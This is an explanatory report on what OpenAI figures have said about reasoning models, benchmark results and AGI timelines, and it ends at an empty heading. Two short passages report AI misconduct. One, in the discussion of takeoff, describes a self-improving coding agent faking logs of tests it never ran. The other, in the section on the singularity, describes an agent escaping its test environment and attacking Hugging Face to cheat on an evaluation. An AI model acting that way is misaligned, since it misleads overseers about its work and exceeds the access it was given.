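# What OpenAI's leaders and researchers have said about reasoning models and the arrival of AGI

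## Reasoning models and Noam Brown's argument about thinking time

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI introduced its first one, o1, in September 2024. Since then, its leaders and researchers have repeatedly said that these models bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) close, and some have given dates. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition excludes systems that need constant human direction and systems that only do well in exams. People at the company do not always use the term this way.

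Before o1, most progress in language models came from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a large body of data. Developers improved their models by making them larger and training them on more text. These models answered immediately, whether the question was easy or hard.

Reasoning models go through a further stage of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and training adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. This is simplest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. With enough of this training, the model learns to write a useful chain of thought, the intermediate steps that come before the answer. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's post introducing o1, reports that the model learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when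 one failed. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, recorded after the launch, researcher Hunter Lightman says he was convinced when a newly trained model beat all the team's purpose-built systems on math tests and its written steps showed it backtracking when an approach failed. He had doubted that a system built to predict the next word would ever do that.

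A longer chain of thought takes more computation each time someone uses the model. Researchers call this computation test-time compute, or inference compute, to distinguish it from the computation used in training.

Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, dates the company's confidence in reasoning models to mid-2023, more than a year before o1. A project called "RLSlow" had just produced the first results that persuaded the team it could scale up the training of these models. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls spending that night at the office with a colleague, trying to take in that they would see "machines meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetime. He wrote this three years later and gives no figures for the results.

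### What o1 and o3 scored

When OpenAI launched o1, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, an exam for the strongest high school mathematicians in the United States. One plots accuracy against RL training compute and the other against test-time compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale. In both, accuracy rises in roughly a straight line, which means that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of percentage points. Steady gains therefore require exponentially growing compute.

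GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general-purpose model, solved 12% of the 2024 AIME problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with a single attempt per problem. o1's score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and to 93% when OpenAI ranked 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function.

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI previewed o3, the successor to o1. Willison's *Live blog* (2024) recorded o3's score on the same exam as 96.7%. Its results on two other tests drew more attention. o3 solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from the research group Epoch AI, on which no earlier model had passed 2%. The other test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of visual puzzles that people find easy, in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. GPT-3 had scored 0% on it in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, reported in *OpenAI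 o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that o3 scored 75.7% with modest computation and 87.5% with 172 times as much.

The second pair of numbers allows a rough estimate of how much the extra compute improved the score. A 172-fold increase in compute, or about 2.24 tenfold steps, raised the score by 11.8 points, which is about 5.3 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, gaining the missing 12.5 points would take roughly another 230-fold increase. This estimate is unreliable because it extends a line through only two measurements near the top of the scale, where gains usually shrink. ARC Prize later estimated that the two settings cost $26 and $4,560 per puzzle, compared with about $5 to pay a person. The organization responded by requiring all reported results to include efficiency, because readers could no longer learn much about a system from its score alone.

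The low-compute setting used 6 attempts per puzzle and the high-compute setting used 1,024, but both averaged about 56,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt. The extra compute therefore went into more attempts, not longer ones. The result supports the general claim that more computation at the time of use raises scores, but it is weaker evidence for the narrower claim that a longer chain of thought does.

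The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was not the model ARC Prize had tested in December. According to OpenAI, as reported in ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the public model accepted images, came with less test-time compute, and was tuned for chat and products. OpenAI had also included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles in the December preview's training, but did not do so for the public model. On ARC-AGI-1, the released o3 scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it failed to return answers to most of the puzzles, so ARC Prize did not publish a score. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor test, it scored below 3%.

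The FrontierMath result also shrank, from 25% to about 10%, when Epoch AI tested the released o3, as Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3*. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, but this became public only on the day it announced o3. It also had access to many of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the 25% was accurate but would not vouch for it without an independent test. Neither figure is exact, since in June 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

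### Claims of AGI at the launches

In early December 2024, days after the full release of o1 and before o3 was public, the OpenAI employee Vahid Kazemi made the boldest claim. He posted that "in my opinion we have already achieved AGI," and that o1 made this clearer. Noor Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that Kazemi granted the models were not better than every human at every task, and claimed only that they were better than most humans at most tasks. This was one employee's personal opinion, and his definition of AGI left out the OpenAI charter's references to autonomy and economically valuable work.

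OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more restrained about o3, which he said began the "next phase" of AI. Willison noticed that nobody on the announcement stream used the term AGI except in the benchmark's name. Others did speculate about whether o3 was AGI, and François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, replied the same day. Goldman (2024), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's new o3 'reasoning' models begin the 'next phase'*, called his answer an unequivocal no. But Chollet thought o3 had fixed a basic weakness of earlier language models, which could apply patterns they had absorbed but not recombine them for an unfamiliar task. He argued that no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 to the same point.

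He argued that o3 was not AGI because it still failed some easy puzzles, even at its high-compute setting. He proposed that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. He also predicted that o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with high compute. The released model scored less than 3%, which is consistent with his prediction, though it used far less compute than the preview.

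Announcing o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, in April 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they were the first models that leading scientists had credited with "legitimately good and useful novel ideas" (Fortune, 2025). This is second-hand testimony from unnamed scientists, but it is more useful than Kazemi's claim because outsiders can look for the ideas. By September 2026 Pachocki was describing reasoning models as starting to push the boundaries of science.

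### Brown's case for thinking time

Noam Brown, a researcher on o1, has given the fullest explanation of why these results should change estimates of when AGI will arrive. Before working on language models, he worked on AI for games. As a graduate student he built the first AI to beat the best humans at no-limit poker, and he later worked on Cicero, which ranked in the top 10% of human players at the negotiation game Diplomacy.

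Brown told Sequoia Capital that reasoning helps with problems where finding an answer is much harder than checking it. A Sudoku is one example, because anyone can recognize a correct solution, and trying possibilities for long enough will produce one. Extra thought doesn't help someone who is asked for the capital of Bhutan and doesn't know it, even if they think for two years.

Game-playing systems did much better when they had time to think before acting. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat top Go players, took about 30 seconds over each move, and it was noticeably worse than the best humans when its builders made it play instantly. Brown saw the same benefit in poker, Diplomacy and the card game Hanabi. In a 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he said the gain was equal to making the model 1,000 to 100,000 times bigger.

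Language models in 2021 had nothing like this. They answered immediately, and the search methods used in games did not carry over to them; the one AlphaGo used does not even work in poker. So when OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever asked Brown over a meal in late 2021 how far off AGI was, Brown said it was "quite far away." He thought larger models would keep improving, but he expected the money to run out before superintelligence arrived unless somebody found a general way for models to reason, which he assumed would take a long time. Sutskever agreed that something was missing but suspected it might not be so hard to find. Brown did not know that people at OpenAI were already working on the problem.

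Brown now says he overestimated how long it would take. By October or November 2023, after he had joined OpenAI, he considered the evidence for the new method conclusive. He saw o1 as a general version of what AlphaGo had done for Go, because the same model could spend longer on a proof, a program or a chemistry question. This removed the obstacle behind his original estimate, so he had to shorten it.

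Brown's argument is sound as an argument about his own earlier reasoning. Concluding that AGI is near also requires assuming that no comparable obstacle remains, and Brown's own remarks give some reason to doubt that. He calls the models geniuses on their first day in a job, because they do not get better at a task by repeating it. He also thinks they need far more data than people do to learn the same thing, and he ranks this among the most important unsolved research questions. Both limitations matter a good deal if AGI is defined in terms of economically valuable work.

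Brown also doesn't think language models can simply repeat every stage of AlphaGo's progress. AlphaGo learned from human games and then gained from search during play, and its successors went far beyond human level by playing against themselves. Language models have been through versions of the first two stages, but self-play is harder to copy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play leads toward a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Mathematics has no such opponent. If one model set problems for another, it could win by asking for 30-digit multiplications, and neither would learn anything useful.

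Brown also says that thinking time helps only if the pretrained model is already good enough to use it. He doubts it would have achieved much with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, just as a pigeon would not get better at chess by thinking for a thousand years.

### Cost, time and diminishing returns

In a post on the day o1 launched, Brown wrote that OpenAI wanted later versions to think "for hours, days, even weeks" (quoted on the website LifeArchitect in *o1*, 2024). He conceded that this would be expensive and asked what price people would put on a new cancer drug or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. By the time of the Latent Space interview, the models could think for about 15 minutes.

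Brown named two limits on extending thinking time. One is money, since each extension costs more than the last. The other is the time experiments take. Researchers can test a model that answers instantly many times in a day, but if a model thinks for three weeks, an evaluation takes at least three weeks, and they often need its result before they can choose the next experiment. Brown called this the strongest case for long timelines. He thought it would slow progress most in fields like drug discovery, where finding out whether a treatment extends life takes years however fast the model is.

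In November 2025, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford used OpenAI's own charts to develop the argument about cost. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares how o1's accuracy rises with test-time compute and with RL training compute. A hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL training compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL slope is about half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so RL needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, or a 10,000-fold increase to match a hundredfold increase in test-time compute. A chart from the o3 launch is consistent with this, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold.

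That is also a much better return on test-time compute than in the ARC-AGI example, at 30 points per tenfold increase in compute compared with 5.3. Ord's figure comes from the steep middle of the curve, while the ARC-AGI figure comes from near the top and reflects more attempts rather than longer ones. The gain from more compute therefore depends heavily on where a model already stands on the benchmark.

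Ord argues that scaling RL has added little to total training compute so far because RL started from almost nothing. Raising RL compute from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute increases the total by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps beyond GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, before scaling RL became too expensive. Further gains would then have to come mainly from longer thinking, which someone must pay for on every use. That is a serious problem for a mass-market chatbot, but much less of one for a question that needs answering only once, like the ones in Brown's launch-day post.

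Epoch AI had reached a similar view some months earlier in *How far can reasoning models scale?*, based on estimates of compute. OpenAI used ten times as much compute to train o3 as o1, a figure that almost certainly refers to the RL stage, and the two models were four months apart. If that pace held, RL compute would catch up with the largest training runs within perhaps a year, and would then grow only as fast as training compute overall, about fourfold a year. Epoch AI acknowledged that it had little evidence, since OpenAI has never published the absolute figures.

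Brown's reply to the worry about cost is that the models are also getting better at thinking. He says o3 does not think for radically longer than the first version of o1, yet is far better. Ord's measurements support this: o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 to reach the same score. Ord credits the saving to the tenfold increase in RL. If he is right, the efficiency Brown points to depends on RL compute, which is getting expensive. But Epoch AI allows that better data and algorithms may have produced much of the saving, in which case progress could continue after growth in compute slows. OpenAI has not published the evidence that would settle this. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that internal results led him to expect the pace to continue, but outsiders cannot check those results.

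### Tasks without checkable answers, and the share due to pretraining

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, but much valuable work has no correct answer to check against. Results released at o1's launch hinted at this problem. Human judges strongly preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and math, but not for some writing tasks. Epoch AI also thought it highly uncertain how far the gains would extend beyond math and code.

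Brown told Latent Space that he was surprised to hear this so often, and answered with the example of Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes a report. There is no formula for the best report on a subject, yet the tool was popular and, in his judgment, did extremely well. A host objected that a report can look good while its content is mediocre. Brown thought that users could tell the difference, and that a subjective measure of success can still be good enough for training.

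This works as what he calls an "existence proof" that RL can help on at least one task with no checkable answer. It does not show that models improve as fast on such tasks as they do in mathematics, and popularity is a loose measure of quality. Pachocki conceded in 2026 that current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-quantify ones. For AGI as the charter defines it, that gap may matter more than how fast models improve at math.

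In the same essay, Pachocki reported that as pretraining improved, the models became much smarter even without any written reasoning, though he gave no measurements. This is consistent with Brown's view, since he had always said that thinking time depends on a strong base model. But it makes it harder to tell how much credit RL deserves for the gains from o1 to its successors, because a newer model's higher score may also come from a better base model or more thinking. Brown allowed for something like this in 2025, when he said that GPT-4.5, which answers without a chain of thought, still made mistakes at tic-tac-toe, but that a future GPT-6 might play it perfectly without one.

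## Sam Altman's forecasts in "Reflections" and "The Gentle Singularity"

Altman's essays contain several dates but very little argument for them, whereas Brown explained why he had shortened his estimate for AGI but did not put a date on it.

Altman gave the earliest of these dates on September 23, 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI launched o1. In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman (2024) wrote that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days (!)" and added that it might take longer. If "a few thousand" means 2,000 to 4,000, the range runs from March 2030 to September 2035. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*, called the phrase "pretty open-ended" and went as high as 5,000 days, which would extend the range to mid-2038. By early December 2026 only about 800 days had passed, so it is too early to score the forecast. Scoring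 it later may also be hard, since OpenAI has never set a threshold for superintelligence.

A year later, Altman moved toward the earlier end of the range. In September 2025, he expected AI to surpass human intelligence by 2030, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (2025).

### "Reflections," January 2025

Most of Altman's *Reflections* (2025) is a memoir of OpenAI's two years since ChatGPT, including the weekend in 2023 when the board fired him. He opens by saying that AI has moved to a "next paradigm of models that can do complex reasoning," but his forecasts take up only a few sentences near the end. He writes that OpenAI is now confident it knows how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it," and that in 2025 the first AI agents may "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies." An agent is a model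 that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor.

Read literally, this commits Altman to less than many readers assumed. He claims to know how to build AGI, but not to have built it, and the essay gives no date for it. He also doesn't specify which traditional understanding of AGI he means. If he means the charter's definition, AGI would have to be very capable. TIME's example of AGI was a system that could manage a complex coding project from start to finish or write a Pulitzer-worthy novel.

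He also offers no technical argument. He cites no benchmark result or scaling trend, and he never says that his confidence comes from reasoning models. Brown's account of o1 would make it plausible to connect the first paragraph to the claim about AGI, but Altman does not make that connection himself.

He came closer to a date in a Bloomberg interview published the same week, on January 5, saying AGI would "probably get developed" during Donald Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. He also called AGI "a very sloppy term." OpenAI had its own five-level scale for tracking progress, and Altman told Bloomberg that some people would call each level AGI, a remark quoted in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. The date is hard to use because the forecast had already come true on the loosest definition when he made it, but could easily fail on the charter's definition.

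Two weeks later, Altman tried to lower expectations. The writer Gwern Branwen had suggested that OpenAI's reasoning models were producing training data for their successors, and that the company might be close to automating AI research. Cryptic posts by OpenAI employees fed the rumor. On January 20, Altman wrote that "we are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it," and told followers to cut their expectations "100x" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*). Brown had posted the previous Friday that "plenty of unsolved research problems remain." None of this contradicts "Reflections," but people easily conflated Altman's statements. Nolan's article, for example, attributes the "few thousand days" line to "Reflections," where it does not appear.

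### "The Gentle Singularity," June 2025

Altman was much bolder five months later in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), which begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In AI circles, "takeoff" means the point when AI begins to improve itself. The "singularity" is the period that follows, when technology changes too fast for anyone to predict the outcome. Altman calls it gentle because he expects people to experience it as a series of wonders that soon become routine.

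"The Gentle Singularity" gives something of an argument for its forecasts. Altman writes that the scientific insights behind GPT-4 and o3 were hard-won but "will take us very far," and he concludes that the least likely part of the work is over. The two models roughly correspond to the two methods described earlier, pretraining and RL. He says researchers are using the resulting tools to build better AI. He calls this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement," while conceding that it differs from an AI rewriting its own code without human help. If AI eventually lets researchers do ten years of work in one year, or in a month, he expects progress to speed up accordingly. He also expects revenue to pay for more data centers and robots eventually to build more robots, which would speed up progress further.

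Altman's evidence that the process had begun was thin. He said scientists had told him that AI made them two or three times more productive, but he gave no names or measurements. The economist Robin Hanson objected that their wages should then have risen two- or threefold as well. That objection is weak because pay follows productivity slowly and incompletely. Brown's point about slow experiments supports a better objection, which is that a researcher who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for the results.

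"The Gentle Singularity" mentions AGI only once, in an aside implying that the world had "something close to AGI by 2025." Altman instead gave dates for specific capabilities, writing that 2025 "has seen" agents that can do real cognitive work, 2026 "will likely see" systems that can figure out novel insights, and 2027 "may see" robots that can do tasks in the real world. He is less confident about each later year. His claim about agents is also easier to satisfy than the one he made in "Reflections" in January, which required agents to change what companies produce.

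Kahn (2025) argued in the Fortune article *Past the event horizon?* that Altman might be right about takeoff. As evidence, Kahn cited the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent built outside OpenAI by the startup Sakana AI and the researcher Jeff Clune. The agent reads the logs of its test runs, proposes one change to its own code, and tests the new version. It keeps working versions, including weaker ones, so that it does not abandon a promising line of changes too early. After 80 generations, its score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench had risen from 20% to 50%. The improvements also carried over when the researchers swapped in a different language model.

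That is a real but limited example of self-improvement. The agent rewrote the software around the language model, not the model itself, so the gains are little evidence of whether AI can invent a better training method. Kahn was also less sure that the singularity would be "gentle," since the agent had sometimes faked the logs of tests it had not run.

The most detailed criticism came from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He largely accepted the pace Altman predicted. He was willing to assume that takeoff had started, though he called the dated forecasts bold, depending on what "novel insights" and "tasks in the real world" meant. But he argued that Altman's conclusions did not follow from such a fast timeline. Altman reassures readers that people found new things to do after the industrial revolution. Mowshowitz replied that those people were still more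 capable than their tools. In chess, teams of humans and computers beat computers alone for only a brief period, after which the humans added nothing.

Mowshowitz also objected to Altman's safety plan, which is to solve the alignment problem (getting AI to act on what people really want over the long term) and then distribute superintelligence widely. Altman does not explain how to solve alignment. Distributing superintelligence widely may also conflict with alignment, since he wants AI both to give individual users a lot of freedom and to serve what people want collectively.

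The newsletter Faster, Please favors rapid technological progress, but its *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* asked whether Altman's timeline was "too cheery and too short" and pointed out that he was not a disinterested observer.

### Agents and what companies produce

The first of the two parts of the January 2025 forecast came true. In McKinsey's November 2025 survey (Singla, Sukharevsky et al., 2025), 62% of respondents' organizations were at least experimenting with AI agents. But nearly two-thirds had not begun scaling AI of any kind across the enterprise, and only 39% reported any effect on operating profit.

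The next year's survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), covered 1,719 people in May and June. The share of companies scaling agents had risen from 27% to 40% among those with more than $1 billion in revenue but stayed at 22% among smaller ones. The share reporting any profit from AI was essentially unchanged at 37%, yet 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive. These are self-reports, and profit is an imperfect measure of output because a company can produce more and pass the benefit on to its customers.

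Software provides a more direct test. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because developers from the same year might have been using AI privately. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes). They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps did not rise.

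Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to later stages of the work, where people still have to review code and manage releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In the standard formula for combining two such inputs, with equal weights for illustration, a stage that receives code C and human effort H produces (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). If C and H start equal and H stays fixed, doubling the code raises the stage's output by 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

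The study does not cover software that companies build for internal use, which may matter because 32% of McKinsey's respondents said their organizations had built something with coding agents instead of buying it. Demirer and colleagues also cite a 2025 randomized trial in which coding agents made experienced developers 19% slower, and other studies that found gains of 35% to 40%.

Agents did join the workforce in 2025, and they changed how programmers work. The more consequential half of Altman's forecast was that they might materially change what companies produced that year. The evidence does not show that they did, and even by mid-2026 the change was modest. Altman was not exactly wrong, since he had written only that this "may" happen.

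On August 23, 2026, Altman told the podcaster David Senra that he had expected rapid disruption after GPT-4 appeared in 2023, but that it had not come because "the economy just has so much inertia." People keep buying from the same companies, and Altman still handles his own email by hand despite having a tool that could do it. "We've all been too ambitious on timelines," he said, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*. He mostly blamed the products rather than the models. The Next Web noted that he did not say which of OpenAI's forecasts he now considered wrong.

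His explanation overlaps with that of Demirer and colleagues, but the implications differ. Habits may change once someone designs a better product, whereas a shortage of human reviewers would persist until AI could be trusted to do the reviewing.

### New mathematics in 2026

The forecast of novel insights did much better. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen that it showed the first "glimmer of AI doing new science," though only in "very tiny things" (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*). He thought there was a chance GPT-6 could really do new science.

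On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can ever break down. OpenAI's model proved that such a flow can "blow up," reaching infinite speeds in a finite time. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems before.

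OpenAI, quoted by Willison, said the work began on September 1, when staff heard rumors that two Millennium problems had been solved. They set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. The agents found the proof after about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The work involved about 10,000 agents and cost "millions of dollars," according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

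The rumors are central to a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted their method after hearing about the unpublished work. OpenAI has denied all the allegations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Axios said the episode raised the question of whether researchers can safely use the leading labs' tools on unpublished discoveries.

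The dispute also matters for Altman's forecast, because a model that was pointed toward someone else's method would deserve less credit for the insight. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the solution a milestone and noted that OpenAI's paper describes it as joint work by mathematicians and AI models. Even by OpenAI's account, its researchers learned from the rumors that these problems might be within reach.

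But even if the method came from elsewhere, the agents still had to turn it into a complete proof that a computer could check. In the account Willison quotes, they produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they attempted, including roughly 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. Brown had this kind of long, expensive effort on a single question in mind when o1 launched.

The result does not directly test what Altman told Cowen about GPT-6, because the proof was found by an unreleased model that OpenAI called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra." GPT-6 Astra produced the Lean version.

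Altman's forecast for 2026 was therefore correct, at least in mathematics. A solution to a Millennium problem counts even under a strict reading of "novel insights", a phrase that Mowshowitz had reasonably complained could mean almost anything. The solution is weaker evidence for the forecast in fields where a computer cannot check the answer.

The forecast about robots remains open until the end of 2027. It will be hard to score, because factory robots have done "tasks in the real world" for decades and Altman did not say which new tasks would count.

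### "In the singularity"

In late July 2026, Altman went further on the Relentless podcast. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said. "This is the moment." Days earlier, an agent running on two OpenAI models had escaped its test environment, reached the internet and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) thought the incident lent the remark some support.

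Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed. Jackson accepted that escaping a test environment would be part of a singularity, but said the AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself, "and that didn't happen at all." The models were still pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

Jackson's objection works against the usual idea of the singularity, in which machines overtake humanity in an unmistakable break. It is weaker against Altman's version, in which people stay in control and daily life goes on much as before. Altman had already declared in June 2025 that takeoff was under way, so his July remark mostly repeated the claim with a stronger word. He also named no test that could prove him wrong. As Quiroz-Gutierrez pointed out, if the transformation is as gradual as Altman describes, people could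 treat each new capability as another sign that it has arrived.

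## GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI has arrived

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, Altman compared using it to talking with a PhD-level expert on any subject. He called it a significant step toward AGI but said it still lacked something important. His main example was that the model did not keep learning after its release. A model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, stay fixed after training. The model can use what someone tells it in a conversation, but it doesn't get better at a job by doing it, as Brown also pointed out.

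Asked about GPT-5 on CNBC that week, Altman said AGI was "not a super useful term," according to Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI* (2025). In June, he had said that the same person often defines it differently on different occasions (AI Magazine, 2025). Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, contrasted this with his confidence in January. Altman was right that definitions vary, but his January claim had itself relied on a definition of AGI.

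The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, objected that GPT-5 had delivered neither AGI nor PhD-level cognition. Altman replied to the critics in Wired later that year. He conceded that the launch had been poorly received, but he thought opinion had since turned, and he pointed to scientists who said the model was helping with real research. Altman had also said at the launch that GPT-5 fell short of AGI, but he and Marcus disagreed about whether a model that answers questions like an expert also thinks like one.

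### The Erdős problems

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's science effort, overstated what GPT-5 had done for research. He posted that it had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Erdős problems are questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, many of them open for decades.

Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that tracks the problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation." On the site, "open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the answers. Weil deleted the post, and Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also publicized the results, acknowledged that GPT-5 had found only existing solutions.

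Nobody disputed that GPT-5 had found a forgotten proof in a large, badly indexed literature. Such searches are useful, but they don't show that a model can produce new mathematics. Evidence of that came in 2026, when models produced proofs that no published paper contained.

### Altman's statements in 2026

By the end of 2025, Altman was suggesting that AGI might already have gone by without anyone having defined it, as Windows Central reported from his appearance on the Big Technology Podcast. On July 28, 2026, he told the podcast Invest Like the Best that AGI was very close. According to the Chinese translation of the interview in 龙, *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, he found it hard to name things that GPT-5.6, then OpenAI's latest model, could not do, but he said it could not keep learning in real time or carry out complex physical tasks on its own. He also admitted that the standard for AGI had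 changed, because people at OpenAI would have called such a model AGI in 2019.

Altman had identified the first gap in GPT-5 almost a year earlier, so by his account, rapid progress since then had not removed the main obstacle.

In August, Altman told TIME that by the end of 2026 OpenAI would have an internal system that he would call AGI (Heath, 2026, *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*). This was his most specific date, much narrower than "during Trump's term," but outsiders would struggle to check it because the system could stay inside the company and the test is whether Altman himself would call it AGI.

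On September 1, six days after the TIME article, Heath's podcast released another interview, Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*. In it, Altman called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term," Information Age reported. He still said it was "sort of" here, or "close, at least." Asked how significant a declaration of AGI would be, he answered, "I don't think it matters." He said people at OpenAI talk more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence" than about whether they have reached AGI.

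Altman can predict that he will soon call something AGI and also think the label unimportant without contradicting himself. But if the term is as poorly defined as he says, people can learn little from his forecast about what the system will be able to do. He was a bit more concrete at a preview of GPT-6 Astra for important customers, where he said he expected it to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters," and called that "a very AGI-like thing," according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren*.

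Altman does not appear to have said since then whether the end-of-2026 forecast has come true. In early December, less than four weeks remained before its deadline. One model that could count as fulfilling it is the unreleased one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organizations on September 3, 2026. Brockman ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era," but his other remarks were more tentative. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, quoted him as saying, "It's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era." He thought it would also be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI model. He expected that people looking back in a couple of years would date AGI to "about this time," and said "it might be about this model."

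Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, quotes his plainest statement of that belief: "I think we're there."

Some coverage blurred the distinction. Franzen (2026) wrote in *Welcome to the AGI era* that OpenAI itself said Astra likely marked the onset of AGI. OpenAI's written claims were milder. It called Astra "a generational leap in capability," and five days later its finance chief called it "a major step forward" in *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026).

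A reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept," according to an account from The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). He was referring to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest early investor. Under the original terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. A declaration could therefore have hurt Microsoft badly. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration, and that a verified declaration would also end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. A later revision removed AGI from the agreement.

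This makes it less likely that Brockman was trying to gain an advantage over Microsoft. It also means no panel will examine the claim, so nobody at OpenAI has to say what evidence would justify it.

OpenAI still had other commercial reasons to make the claim. It was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation above $852 billion, and Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, wrote a few days after the launch that "AGI has arrived." Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, so his statement is not independent support.

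### What Astra could do at launch

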